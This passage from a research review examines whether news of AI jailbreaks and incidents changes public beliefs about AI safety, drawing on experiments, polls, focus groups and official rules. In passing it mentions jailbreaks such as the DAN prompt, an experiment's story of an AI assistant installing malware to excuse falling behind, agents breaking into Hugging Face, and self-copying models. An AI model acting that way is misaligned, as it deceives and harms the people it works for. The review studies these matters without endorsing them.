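"Not significant" means that the change could too easily be due to chance, after an adjustment for the number of hypotheses. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few out of 69 will usually look true by luck.

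The headlines made people take existential risk slightly more seriously. The average rise was 0.25 points, the same as if one reader in four had moved up by one point and the rest hadn't changed. In the third experiment, which used a ten-point scale for the same question, the rise was 0.31 points and no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. In every group, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

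Only the fall of 0.42 fits the distraction argument. It was not quite statistically significant, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. The second experiment was the only one with British participants, so the countries may really differ, but chance seems a more likely explanation.

If jailbreak stories work in the same way, a story about an obscene poem should not make readers less worried about weapons. However, these ratings let people report more worry about one risk without reporting less about another. A voter who raises only one issue with a legislator has to choose between risks, as does a government institute with ten testers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, similarly cites Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of future catastrophe affects funding,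 expertise and regulators' attention.

Hoes and Gilardi also didn't ask people what they think AI safety is, so their experiments can't show whether headlines make people think it is mainly about offensive content.

### Does one failure lower trust in every AI system?

People who read that Grok was jailbroken may conclude that Claude and ChatGPT are just as vulnerable. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 people, on whether they make this kind of inference from failures of government AI systems.

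In one study, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, as in the original article, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to make such mistakes in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

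The gap was about the same size in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans, who read about errors in British welfare payments. It was also about the same among 202 people who had trained or worked in technology. In a further experiment, people who did well on a quiz about AI generalised from one algorithm to another just as readily as people who did badly.

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as all alike. To test this, they told some participants that the states' algorithms came from different contractors and had very little in common. The gap between algorithm and person then shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19, and a gap that small could easily be chance. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the added text nearly gave participants the right answer, but it does suggest that people generalise partly because nobody has told them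 that the systems differ.

Participants also generalised less from one algorithm's mistakes to another when a human had the final say. After reading about an algorithm's mistakes in Michigan, they rated the chance that an algorithm in Ohio would err at 5.39 on average, compared with 4.30 if the Ohio algorithm merely assisted a person.

The loss of confidence could discourage people from applying for government benefits. In a sample of 299 Americans, those who had read about a faulty algorithm were about half a point less willing, on a seven-point scale, to apply for disability benefits calculated by an algorithm than those who had read about a faulty official were to apply through another official.

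All of these participants read about a failure, so the experiments can't show how much reading about one lowered their trust. Some may already have thought that algorithms make more mistakes than people.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) compared a harmful version of a story with one in which nothing went wrong. Participants read about an assistant at work, either a human or an AI. In the harmful version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. In the neutral version, the assistant installed ordinary software and continued working. Participants then rated how likely such assistants in general were to act immorally, from 1 to 7.

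| Group that participants rated | After the neutral story | After the harmful story |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The first two rows come from an experiment with 720 people, in which one assistant's misconduct damaged the reputation of its whole group, whether the group was human or not. The last two come from a second experiment, with 684 people, in which the assistant was named Ezal. One bad AI made participants think worse of AIs in general, but one bad human barely changed their view of humans in general.

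Participants thought worse of AIs in general after reading about one malicious AI, but not of humans in general after reading about one malicious human. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. Yet even after reading about the malicious AI, participants rated AIs as less prone to wrongdoing than humans. Reading about one more bad human may have made no difference because participants already knew enough bad humans.

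The AI in this story also acts for its own reasons, so it is more like the agents that broke into Hugging Face than a jailbroken chatbot. In a jailbreak, a person does something wrong, and readers may blame the attacker or the company and think no worse of AI. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the effects of misalignment stories than of jailbreak stories.

Generalising from one jailbreak is also partly reasonable, since some attacks work on several companies' models. But some models are now much harder to break than others, so a reader who thinks all chatbots are equally weak is badly wrong. If Longoni and colleagues are right, reporters could correct much of this misunderstanding by including how other models did on the same test.

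Some jailbreaks also look stupid, which may make matters worse. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a paper which found that people assume whatever is hard for a person is hard for an AI, so they infer too much when an AI fails at a task humans find easy. Almost any adult would see through the empty threat in the DAN prompt, so a reader might wrongly infer that a chatbot the threat worked on is hopeless at everything else.

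Reactions to invented events may also overstate how easily trust falls in real life. *Safety Nudges* (2026) added risk warnings to the chatbots people were using. Afterwards, users rated the answers as less consistently correct and seemed to check individual answers more carefully, but their overall trust in chatbots did not change correspondingly. The two surveys covered different periods, so something other than the warnings could have influenced the ratings. Perhaps people who find a chatbot useful every day have plenty of evidence to weigh against a warning or a headline.

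### What have campaigners found?

People who want stricter rules for AI have run their own tests of which messages work. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the results.

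In the first round, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this version had a "sizable persuasive effect". It says many participants were horrified and that catastrophic risk no longer sounded like fearmongering.

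This is the best evidence that a real AI incident can change minds about catastrophic risk, but it isn't very good. Engagious doesn't say how many people participated or who funded the work. It also made other changes to the script between rounds, such as dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledging that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. Any of these changes, or differences between the people in the two rounds, could have contributed to the result.

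Two incidental results may be more useful than the main one. Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in before the session, despite the national coverage, so an ordinary jailbreak story probably reaches very few people. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Changing people's beliefs about the danger may therefore have little effect on which policies they support.

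In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, 79 per cent of participants said they were more concerned about AI catastrophe after reading about it for about three minutes, and about as many said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The study had only 100 participants, 20 of whom were Wilson's friends and family. The other 80 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

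Wilson asked people how the text had changed their concern but did not measure the concern itself. People who have just read an alarming article and can tell what the researcher hopes to hear will often report being more alarmed. There was no control group, so we can't tell how many of the 79 per cent would have reported the same after reading an unrelated article.

Wilson also misreads an effect size of 0.228 as showing that the pilot's four texts had a moderate impact on concern. The number measures how much the texts differed in their effect on concern, and those differences were not significant. It would be zero if all four texts had raised concern equally, even by a large amount.

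*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk. Their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe, if AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50 per cent before the event to 70 per cent after it. The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But people who choose to attend a talk on AI catastrophe are unusually open to persuasion, and a talk followed by a discussion is a much stronger influence than a news story.

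*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction are the wrong way to mobilise people, because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. People can relate to stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and the paper notes that Google searches for "AI regulation" rose when such stories were in the news in August 2025.

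They also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in between and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

This method ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if they are all persuasive. It doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed, or that anyone would sign a petition. Each theme had only three messages, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and another works at Blue State, a campaign agency.

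Trippenbach and colleagues' findings may be compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi, whose headlines about existential risk did have an effect, because a reader can come to think catastrophe slightly more likely and still do nothing about it. The argument for concrete examples also fits Engagious's finding that the Hugging Face story worked where the executives' warnings had failed. By the same logic, a jailbreak that leaks somebody's messages should worry readers more than one that produces partial instructions for a weapon, because more of them can imagine their own messages being leaked.

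### When does a threat lead to action?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by frightening them. In 1992, the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed that frightened people try to reduce the danger if they believe that a remedy works and that they can use it. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or giving up. Under her theory, people who see no serious threat do nothing.

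Most research on fear appeals concerns health, where readers can often fix the problem themselves, for example by quitting smoking. Someone who reads about a jailbroken chatbot can avoid telling it secrets but can't repair its safeguards. Believing that something can be done about jailbreaks therefore mostly means trusting someone else to do it, such as the developer or a regulator.

The theory predicts that a jailbreak story will make readers feel hopeless if it describes serious danger and gives no sign that anyone can reduce it. The New York Times story about the bomb tutorial came close to fitting this description. Adding that the company fixed the flaw within days should prevent hopelessness, but may lead readers to think that jailbreaks are trivial. A story that explains how much harder some models are to break than others might avoid both problems, because it presents the danger as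 real and the remedy as possible but unfinished.

The focus groups offer some evidence that trust in institutions matters. Engagious found that liberals liked the proposed rules, but some expected companies to flout them or the government to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, but most of those men still supported regulation through a binding international agreement. Most participants in *Don't Listen To Me* also called for stronger protection, even though they had just seen how protection can fail.

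In health research, warnings tend to work better when they include advice. The evidence that frightening people without advice makes them give up is much weaker, so resignation may be less common than the theory suggests.

Making a threat seem closer doesn't reliably alarm people either. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Menon and Zhang told some Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026 and others that it would arrive in 2030 or 2060. The people who expected it soonest were not significantly more alarmed. Menon called beliefs about automation "stubborn". News that a jailbreak works today, on a model readers already use, may worry them less than one would expect.

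Reassuring messages about AI can reduce support for regulation, at least when they concern the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation. News that a company has already patched a jailbreak might have the same effect.

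### The missing experiment

A direct test would need at least six groups, with participants assigned to them at random.

| Story | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A company launches an AI product, with no mention of safety | Nothing: this is the control |
| Researchers jailbreak a chatbot and it produces insults | Whether readers come to see safety as a matter of offensive content |
| Researchers jailbreak the same chatbot and it produces weapon instructions | Whether danger alone makes safety seem hopeless |
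| The weapon story, plus evidence that better safeguards make attacks much more expensive | Whether a possible remedy prevents hopelessness |
| The weapon story, plus news that the company fixed the flaw within days | Whether a quick fix makes the problem seem trivial |
| Researchers attack the chatbot and fail | Whether good news reassures people |

The control group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read nothing. A study of jailbreak news should instead give its control group a story about AI that doesn't involve a jailbreak, so that any difference comes from the jailbreak and not just from reading about AI. The stories should be about equally long and name the same company, and none should describe the jailbreak technique.

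The news stories used in the study should also be true. Researchers who show people false news normally have to correct it afterwards, and a correction before the follow-up survey would spoil the results. To get true stories about both insults and weapons, the researchers could jailbreak the same model for each and tell each group about only one result. Any quick fix or failed attack in the stories would have to be real too, so the researchers might need to work with a developer and use several versions of its model.

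The survey should begin with an open question asking for an example of unsafe AI, so that no earlier question suggests an answer. People who don't know which story each participant read would then sort the answers into categories such as offensive content, weapons and cyberattacks. Later questions should ask whether safeguards are worth having, how serious the harm from jailbreaks could be and whether companies will fix the problem without outside pressure. Some questions could be reused from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which surveyed people before and after they read about loss of control and the effectiveness of AI safety testing.

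Participants should also rate a rival company's chatbot, to show whether they generalise from one model to all. Researchers should ask them whether the government ought to fund the testing of AI models. An offer to donate part of their payment to such work would show whether those who say yes mean it.

Researchers should compare the groups' answers to find out whether the story changed people's minds, rather than asking participants directly. The weakness of Wilson's pilot was that it relied on participants to notice and report any change themselves.

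The same people should answer the questions again about four weeks later. This matters most for the open question. Someone who has just read about a chatbot's insults will give insults as an example of unsafe AI because they are fresh in the mind. If they still give that example a month later, the story has probably changed what "unsafe AI" means to them.

The experiment would have to be large, because one news story is unlikely to change many minds. Suppose half of the control group thinks safeguards are worth having, and the researchers want to detect a rise or fall of five percentage points. With the usual standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), the number needed in each group is about

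n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups. For 50 and 55 per cent this gives just over 1,560, so 1,570 people per group would leave a small margin. Six groups would need 9,420. Wilson's pilot had 25 people per text, far too few to detect a difference of this size.

Some people will not return for the follow-up. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), who tested material meant to counter election misinformation, surveyed 5,432 American voters, and 4,385 of them (81 per cent) answered again one to three weeks later. At that rate, the jailbreak experiment would have to start with nearly 11,700 people, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments combined, to finish with 9,420. Wilson paid about $1.57 per person on Prolific, so both waves together might cost around $33,000. A longer survey or a properly representative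 sample would cost more.

The researchers should check participants' attention before showing them the story rather than afterwards. Manoli and colleagues excluded 16 per cent of their participants in one experiment and 21 per cent in the other, many for failing questions about what they had read. If one jailbreak story is harder to follow than another, excluding people for failing such questions would remove different sorts of people from each group, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

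They should also decide in advance which comparisons matter most. Six groups and several questions allow dozens of comparisons, and some would look significant by chance. If they chose three main tests and applied the standard correction for multiple comparisons, they would need about 2,080 people per group instead of 1,570.

Even this experiment would measure only how people respond to one story they are paid to read. In ordinary life, most would scroll past it, and a few would see dozens like it over several years. An extra group could receive a different jailbreak story every week for a month, to test whether repetition makes people more concerned or just tired of the subject.

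## What do polls show about public beliefs, before and after publicised attacks?

Nobody has run that experiment, but the polling firm Civiqs has asked Americans something close to its opening question. Between April and August 2025, it asked more than 10,000 people, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" (*Public Perceptions of AI*, 2025). People answered in their own words, and Civiqs sorted the answers by the worry each person expressed most strongly.

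None of its 11 categories is offensive content. Mistakes and false information came first, with 21 per cent, followed by malicious use (14 per cent), weak control and regulation (12 per cent) and people's growing dependence on AI (11 per cent). Job losses, deepfakes, AI that escapes human control, privacy and bias each got between 7 and 9 per cent. The environment and cheating at school together made up the last 3 per cent.

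This is good evidence that most Americans don't think of unsafe AI as rude AI. Other categories probably include a little offensive content, since Civiqs put one complaint about AI spreading hate under deepfakes and one mention of harassment under malicious use. Civiqs also left out a small group who did not think AI was unsafe or weren't sure, which could well include people who see safeguards as a matter of manners.

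But the question was about AI, not about AI safety as a line of work. No pollster seems to have asked the public what they think that work involves.

People also worry about many dangers that they don't bring up themselves. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults about a list of dangers. About half were "very concerned" about AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids (51 per cent), biological or chemical weapons (48 per cent) and AI that humans can no longer control (46 per cent). Only 8 per cent of the people in Civiqs' poll had volunteered runaway AI as their main worry, and weapons had no category of their own. Much of the gap arises because Verasight let people be very concerned about every danger, while Civiqs counted one worry per person. Agenda-setting theory is mostly about what comes to mind without a prompt, so Civiqs' question tests it better.

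Everyday worries also ranked highest in a much larger Anthropic survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear (64 per cent), ahead of depending on AI to think (56 per cent) and misinformation (52 per cent).

If the public cares about offensive content, it may be because of the danger to children. In a summer 2026 survey for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 61 per cent of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on children's safety online over the next ten years. Only privacy and data security worried more people, at 69 per cent. We can't tell from the question whether they were thinking of obscene chatbots, bad advice or predators.

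### Do people think AI safety is hopeless or trivial?

In a Civiqs poll, 65 per cent of respondents said they did not generally trust AI to be safe, and 19 per cent said they did. People can distrust AI and still believe it could be made safer. The 12 per cent who complained of weak control, for example, presumably think stronger control would help.

No pollster seems to have asked whether anyone can make AI safe at all. The closest question is from a poll that The Economist/YouGov (2026) finished on June 1, which asked 1,604 Americans whether they agreed that "If anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, then everyone on earth will die". Of these, 22 per cent agreed, 50 per cent disagreed and 28 per cent weren't sure. People who agree must think that no safeguard could control such a system. But those who disagree don't necessarily trust safeguards, since they may just doubt that a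 superintelligence would try to kill anyone.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause humanity significant harm if companies develop it "without proper safeguards". A pollster would also have to ask how likely people think harm is with proper safeguards to learn whether they think safeguards help.

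That leaves questions about policy. People who thought safety was hopeless would have little reason to want the government to review models, so strong support for review should mean that few people hold that view. Several polls from the summer of 2026 bear on this. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked 1,007 likely voters about different kinds of oversight and published the full wording in *AI Toplines* (2026). Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters for the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI rules. A university team surveyed 5,154 adults for Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

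| Poll | What people could support | The alternative | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11 | Required safety measures for the most advanced models | No regulation, with users responsible for illegal acts | 78% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11 | Formal government review before wide release | Companies mostly test their own models, and the government steps in after problems | 68% | 20% |
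| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11 | Government safety testing | Oppose it | 59% | 23% |
| ARI, May 8–10 (Republicans only) | Power to delay a model that experts have found dangerous | No such power | 81% | 8% |
| Verasight, June 18–19 | Power to block a model found to pose a risk | Oppose it | 81% | 19% |
| Rutgers, July 5–August 1 | Strict regulation because of AI's risks | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | 25% |

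The three AI Policy Institute figures differ by 19 points, even though they come from the same people on the same two days. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute takes this as a sign that support holds however the question is worded. That is fair, since oversight won every time. But comparing pollsters who word the question differently could show a 19-point "shift" when nobody had changed their mind.

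The 68 per cent support for formal review is a reasonable measure of what voters want, although the question first compared such a review with the one for new drugs, which probably raised support. ARI's 81 per cent is less informative. ARI asked whether, if national security experts had already found a serious cyber or biological threat, the government should be able to delay the model's release "until those risks are addressed". That wording assumes the risks can be addressed. A Republican who thought safeguards were useless could still say yes because they wanted a long delay.

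ARI also asked voters to choose between a former White House official who wanted to "let the private sector cook" and the Treasury Secretary, who promised to make sure "that things stay safe". Twelve per cent chose the former official.

The best available test of hopelessness about AI safety is probably a poll by the AI Policy Institute. It asked people to choose between required guardrails and a ban on building more powerful systems. Someone who believed that guardrails always fail should prefer the ban, but respondents chose guardrails by 66 per cent to 21. The test is weak because the question described guardrails as preventing AI from being used to make bioweapons, so people had no reason to consider whether they would work. The proposed ban would also end once research had proved more powerful systems safe, which a hopeless person would never expect to happen.

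So hopelessness doesn't look common, but nobody has measured it. The polls give better evidence on whether people think AI safety is trivial, and few seem to. In Verasight's survey, 10 per cent were not at all concerned about AI-assisted cyberattacks, and 13 per cent about weapons. Few people trust companies to fix things by themselves. Among voters polled by the AI Policy Institute, 24 per cent preferred safety standards led by companies and 62 per cent preferred standards led by the government. But in a May 2026 Fox News poll, 54 per cent of voters thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for dealing with AI, and 51 per cent thought the federal government should.

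### Did opinion change when the government restricted Claude Fable 5?

The US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and a related model in mid-June 2026 and relaxed the controls about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). The Annenberg center happened to survey Americans about AI both before and after the restriction began. The first wave ran from February 17 to March 20. The second began on June 16, days after the restriction started, and ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

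Annenberg's comparison is unusually good because the center drew its panel at random from the population instead of taking volunteers from the web, and 1,241 of the 1,320 people in the second wave had also answered in the first. Each wave has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The margin for a difference between two such waves is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points, and about 4 for shares near 20 per cent.

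| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% | −2 |
| Had used AI almost every day in the past month | 22% | 16% | −6 |
| Had not used AI in the past month | 16% | 21% | +5 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over ten years | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 |
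| The government has done too much to regulate AI | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 |
| Support new data centres in their area | 21.3% | 14.4% | −6.9 |

Although opinion on data centres changed a great deal, general opinion of AI hardly changed. If anything, slightly fewer people expected AI to be bad for the country. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reached the same conclusion in its announcement.

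Annenberg did not test the fall in daily use for significance, but it is too large to be due to chance. Fear about safety seems an unlikely cause, because people's expectations of AI did not worsen. The summer holidays may explain part of the fall, because daily use fell most among people under 30, from 25 to 14 per cent.

The answers on regulation are slightly more consistent with an effect. Among people who took part in both waves, the share who thought the government had done too little rose by 3.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.3 to +7.1). A real rise of a few points is quite possible, but it could have come from the restriction, the jailbreak report that preceded it or something unrelated.

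Half of the second wave's respondents answered between June 16 and 28, during the restriction, and half between July 7 and 19, after it. Annenberg has not published separate results for the two halves, and doing so would probably not help much. Each half has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so a gap of less than about 7 points between them could be due to sampling error.

The larger problem is that Annenberg didn't ask about safeguards. If the Fable 5 story had convinced a tenth of Americans that safeguards are pointless, these questions might not have detected it.

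The AI Policy Institute also polled voters before and after the restriction began. On June 10–11, 71 per cent thought that keeping powerful AI from America's enemies mattered more than innovation. On June 18, 67 per cent of 1,023 voters gave the equivalent answer to a similar question, according to the institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026). The difference is within the margin of error, and the institute had reworded both options. There is no sign that the government's restriction of an AI model on security grounds made voters care more about security.

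The most likely reason is that most people hadn't followed the story. On June 18–19, while the restriction was in force, Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether "the model" was safe. In response, 56 per cent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic. Only 51 per cent of the sample had heard of Claude. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reported that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic, but that holds only for the 44 per cent who chose one or the other.

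Similarly, a poll earlier in the year for ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy, found that 56 per cent of adults had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Most people in Engagious's focus groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face break-in either.

The news also had little room to raise support for safety rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans already wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred speed. A few days into the restriction, an Economist/YouGov poll (2026) found that 68 per cent thought AI needed government regulation and 13 per cent did not. A single poll can't show a change, but this result doesn't suggest that the public had only just started paying attention to the subject.

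### Why have Americans become more negative about AI?

Over a longer period, opinion of AI has worsened. Quinnipiac University polled adults by telephone in April 2025 and again in March 2026. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 per cent, barely more than the margin of error.

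All of this happened before the Fable 5 restriction and the Hugging Face break-in, so neither can be the cause. Earlier stories, such as NBC's test of ChatGPT in October 2025, appeared between the two polls. One might expect stories about broken safeguards to damage people's trust in the information AI gives them, but that trust was almost unchanged.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) has yearly figures going back further. In 2023, 40 per cent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good. That fell to 31 per cent by 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Jailbreak stories appeared throughout, including DAN, the bomb recipes and Cisco's test of DeepSeek, yet people grew less worried for the first two years. Steady coverage of jailbreaks evidently isn't enough to turn opinion against AI, though opinion might have improved faster without it.

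Worry about jobs is a much more likely explanation for the recent decline in public opinion of AI. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose 14 points to 70 per cent, while the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points. Gallup found the sharpest change among people aged 18 to 29. The share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose 11 points in a year to 47 per cent, while the share who expected it to destroy jobs rose 13 points to 75 per cent. These parallel rises don't prove that one belief caused the other, but young people looking for a first job have an obvious reason to hold both.

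Opposition to data centres is harder to interpret. Public First, which polled 2,007 adults for ITIF (2026) in August, thinks it reflects "growing concern about AI in general". If so, Annenberg's 12-point rise could be a reaction to AI news, including news of jailbreaks, and not to the data centres themselves. The AI Policy Institute's poll gives this some support. In that poll, 57 per cent of voters wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was to allow it with no AI rules, but only 38 per cent did when the alternative included AI guardrails. Those guardrails included retraining for workers, however, so concern about jobs rather than safety may explain some of the difference.

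There are better reasons to doubt Public First's explanation. In Annenberg's survey, opposition to data centres rose but general concern about AI did not. In its slides for the same project, *The opposition to data centers* (2026), Public First also calls the opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon" that has grown since January. People in other countries read about the same jailbreaks, so a change confined to America more likely has American causes, such as electricity bills. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72 per cent of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason and 64 per cent gave water use, but they chose from a list of only three items, which did not include distrust of AI.

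Party politics also affects public trust in AI. Rutgers found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46 per cent in the summer of 2026, almost the same as in late 2024, but Democrats' confidence had dropped from 56 to 44 per cent and Republicans' had risen from 45 to 56. The change of president is a more plausible explanation for this than jailbreak news, which gives Republicans no reason to trust AI more.

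Rutgers also found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 per cent in nearly two years. The researchers collected the later answers between July 5 and August 1, some before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and some after. The break-in could have contributed to the rise, but so could other events in that period, including the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Nobody can use the Annenberg data to test the effect of worries about children either, because the center asked about children's safety only in the second wave.

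### Do people in other countries see it differently?

Most polls on the subject are American. The best evidence from elsewhere is in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, where Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. They asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

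People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as for either of the proposals' other features. The preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and in China it was too small to rule out chance. Support for safety is therefore unlikely to be a product of American news, but the proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, not the misuse of chatbots.

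Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people only once, so their results can't show whether opinion changed. They compare AI with nuclear power, where opinion has responded strongly to dramatic events. If AI is similar, a serious accident might change opinion in a way that demonstrations haven't. They also found that respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others. Policymakers mostly belong to that group, so a national poll may overstate how much safety matters to them.

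### How much can polls credit to jailbreak news?

The polls give no good reason to think that jailbreak news has changed public opinion so far. The large changes in opinion came at times that don't match the news, concerned jobs and data centres, or split along party lines. Jailbreak news may still have had a small effect, which surveys of this size could not detect.

If a jailbreak story reached one adult in five and persuaded one in ten of them that safeguards aren't worth having, the share of all adults with that view would rise by two percentage points. By the formula for the missing experiment, detecting that rise reliably from an even split would take about 9,800 people in each of two polls, one before the story and one after. Weighting makes a survey less precise, so with Annenberg's weighting each poll would need more than 16,000 people, compared with the roughly 1,300 Annenberg had.

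Anthropic's survey is large enough to detect a change in public beliefs after a publicised attack, and the company plans to repeat it. However, it would need to add a question about whether safeguards are worth having. Because Anthropic sells chatbots, people might reasonably prefer that someone without that interest ask the question.

Jailbreak stories also appear so often that pollsters rarely have a period without them to use as a baseline, so rarer events are easier to study. Civiqs collected answers every day in 2025, and between April and August the gap between those who distrusted AI's safety and those who trusted it widened only from 43 to 46 points. If Civiqs has kept asking, it could compare the weeks before and after the incident of July 21, 2026, which was not a jailbreak, to see whether trust fell unusually fast. Such a fall would be the best polling evidence yet that an AI incident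 had changed public opinion.

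## How do official reports, standards and laws use jailbreak research?

Officials can learn about jailbreaks by reading the research or running their own tests, even if public opinion doesn't change. A jailbreak finding might prompt a new rule, support something officials had already decided, or become a test that developers have to run. The main official texts since 2023 include examples of the last two, but no clear case of a finding that prompted a rule, which is what people usually mean when they say that jailbreaks shape policy.

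### Tests that developers have to run

President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (October 30, 2023) gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. It also required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how their models did in red-teaming tests and what they had done to improve the results. Until the guidelines were ready, developers had to report any tests they had already run on these dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and models that copy themselves.

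The order defined red-teaming loosely, as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law pointed out that such testing need not involve an attack or concern security. A company that checked its chatbot for biased answers, without trying to trick it, could have called this red-teaming.

The order's reporting duty applied to a model even if its developer had added safeguards that "attempt to prevent users" from exploiting its dangerous abilities, so no company could avoid the duty by promising that its model would refuse dangerous requests. The order doesn't explain this clause, which makes sense only if safeguards can fail. Jailbreaks are an obvious reason for it, and another is that somebody might steal a model and strip out its safeguards.

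The White House was already backing the DEF CON red-teaming contest when Zou and colleagues published their automated attacks, since the contest took place two weeks later and must have taken months to organise. Their paper came out three months before the order, so the timing fits the idea that jailbreak research prompted it, but the order's safety provisions cite laws and earlier orders, not research or news. Those provisions no longer apply, as the AGORA database of AI policies lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

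The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers who sign its *Safety & Security Chapter* promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. They must also test these safeguards, using testers who are at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. A developer that expects misuse by expert hackers therefore can't rely on a test that only replays well-known attacks.

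The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The code's safety chapter applies only to makers of the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such makers.

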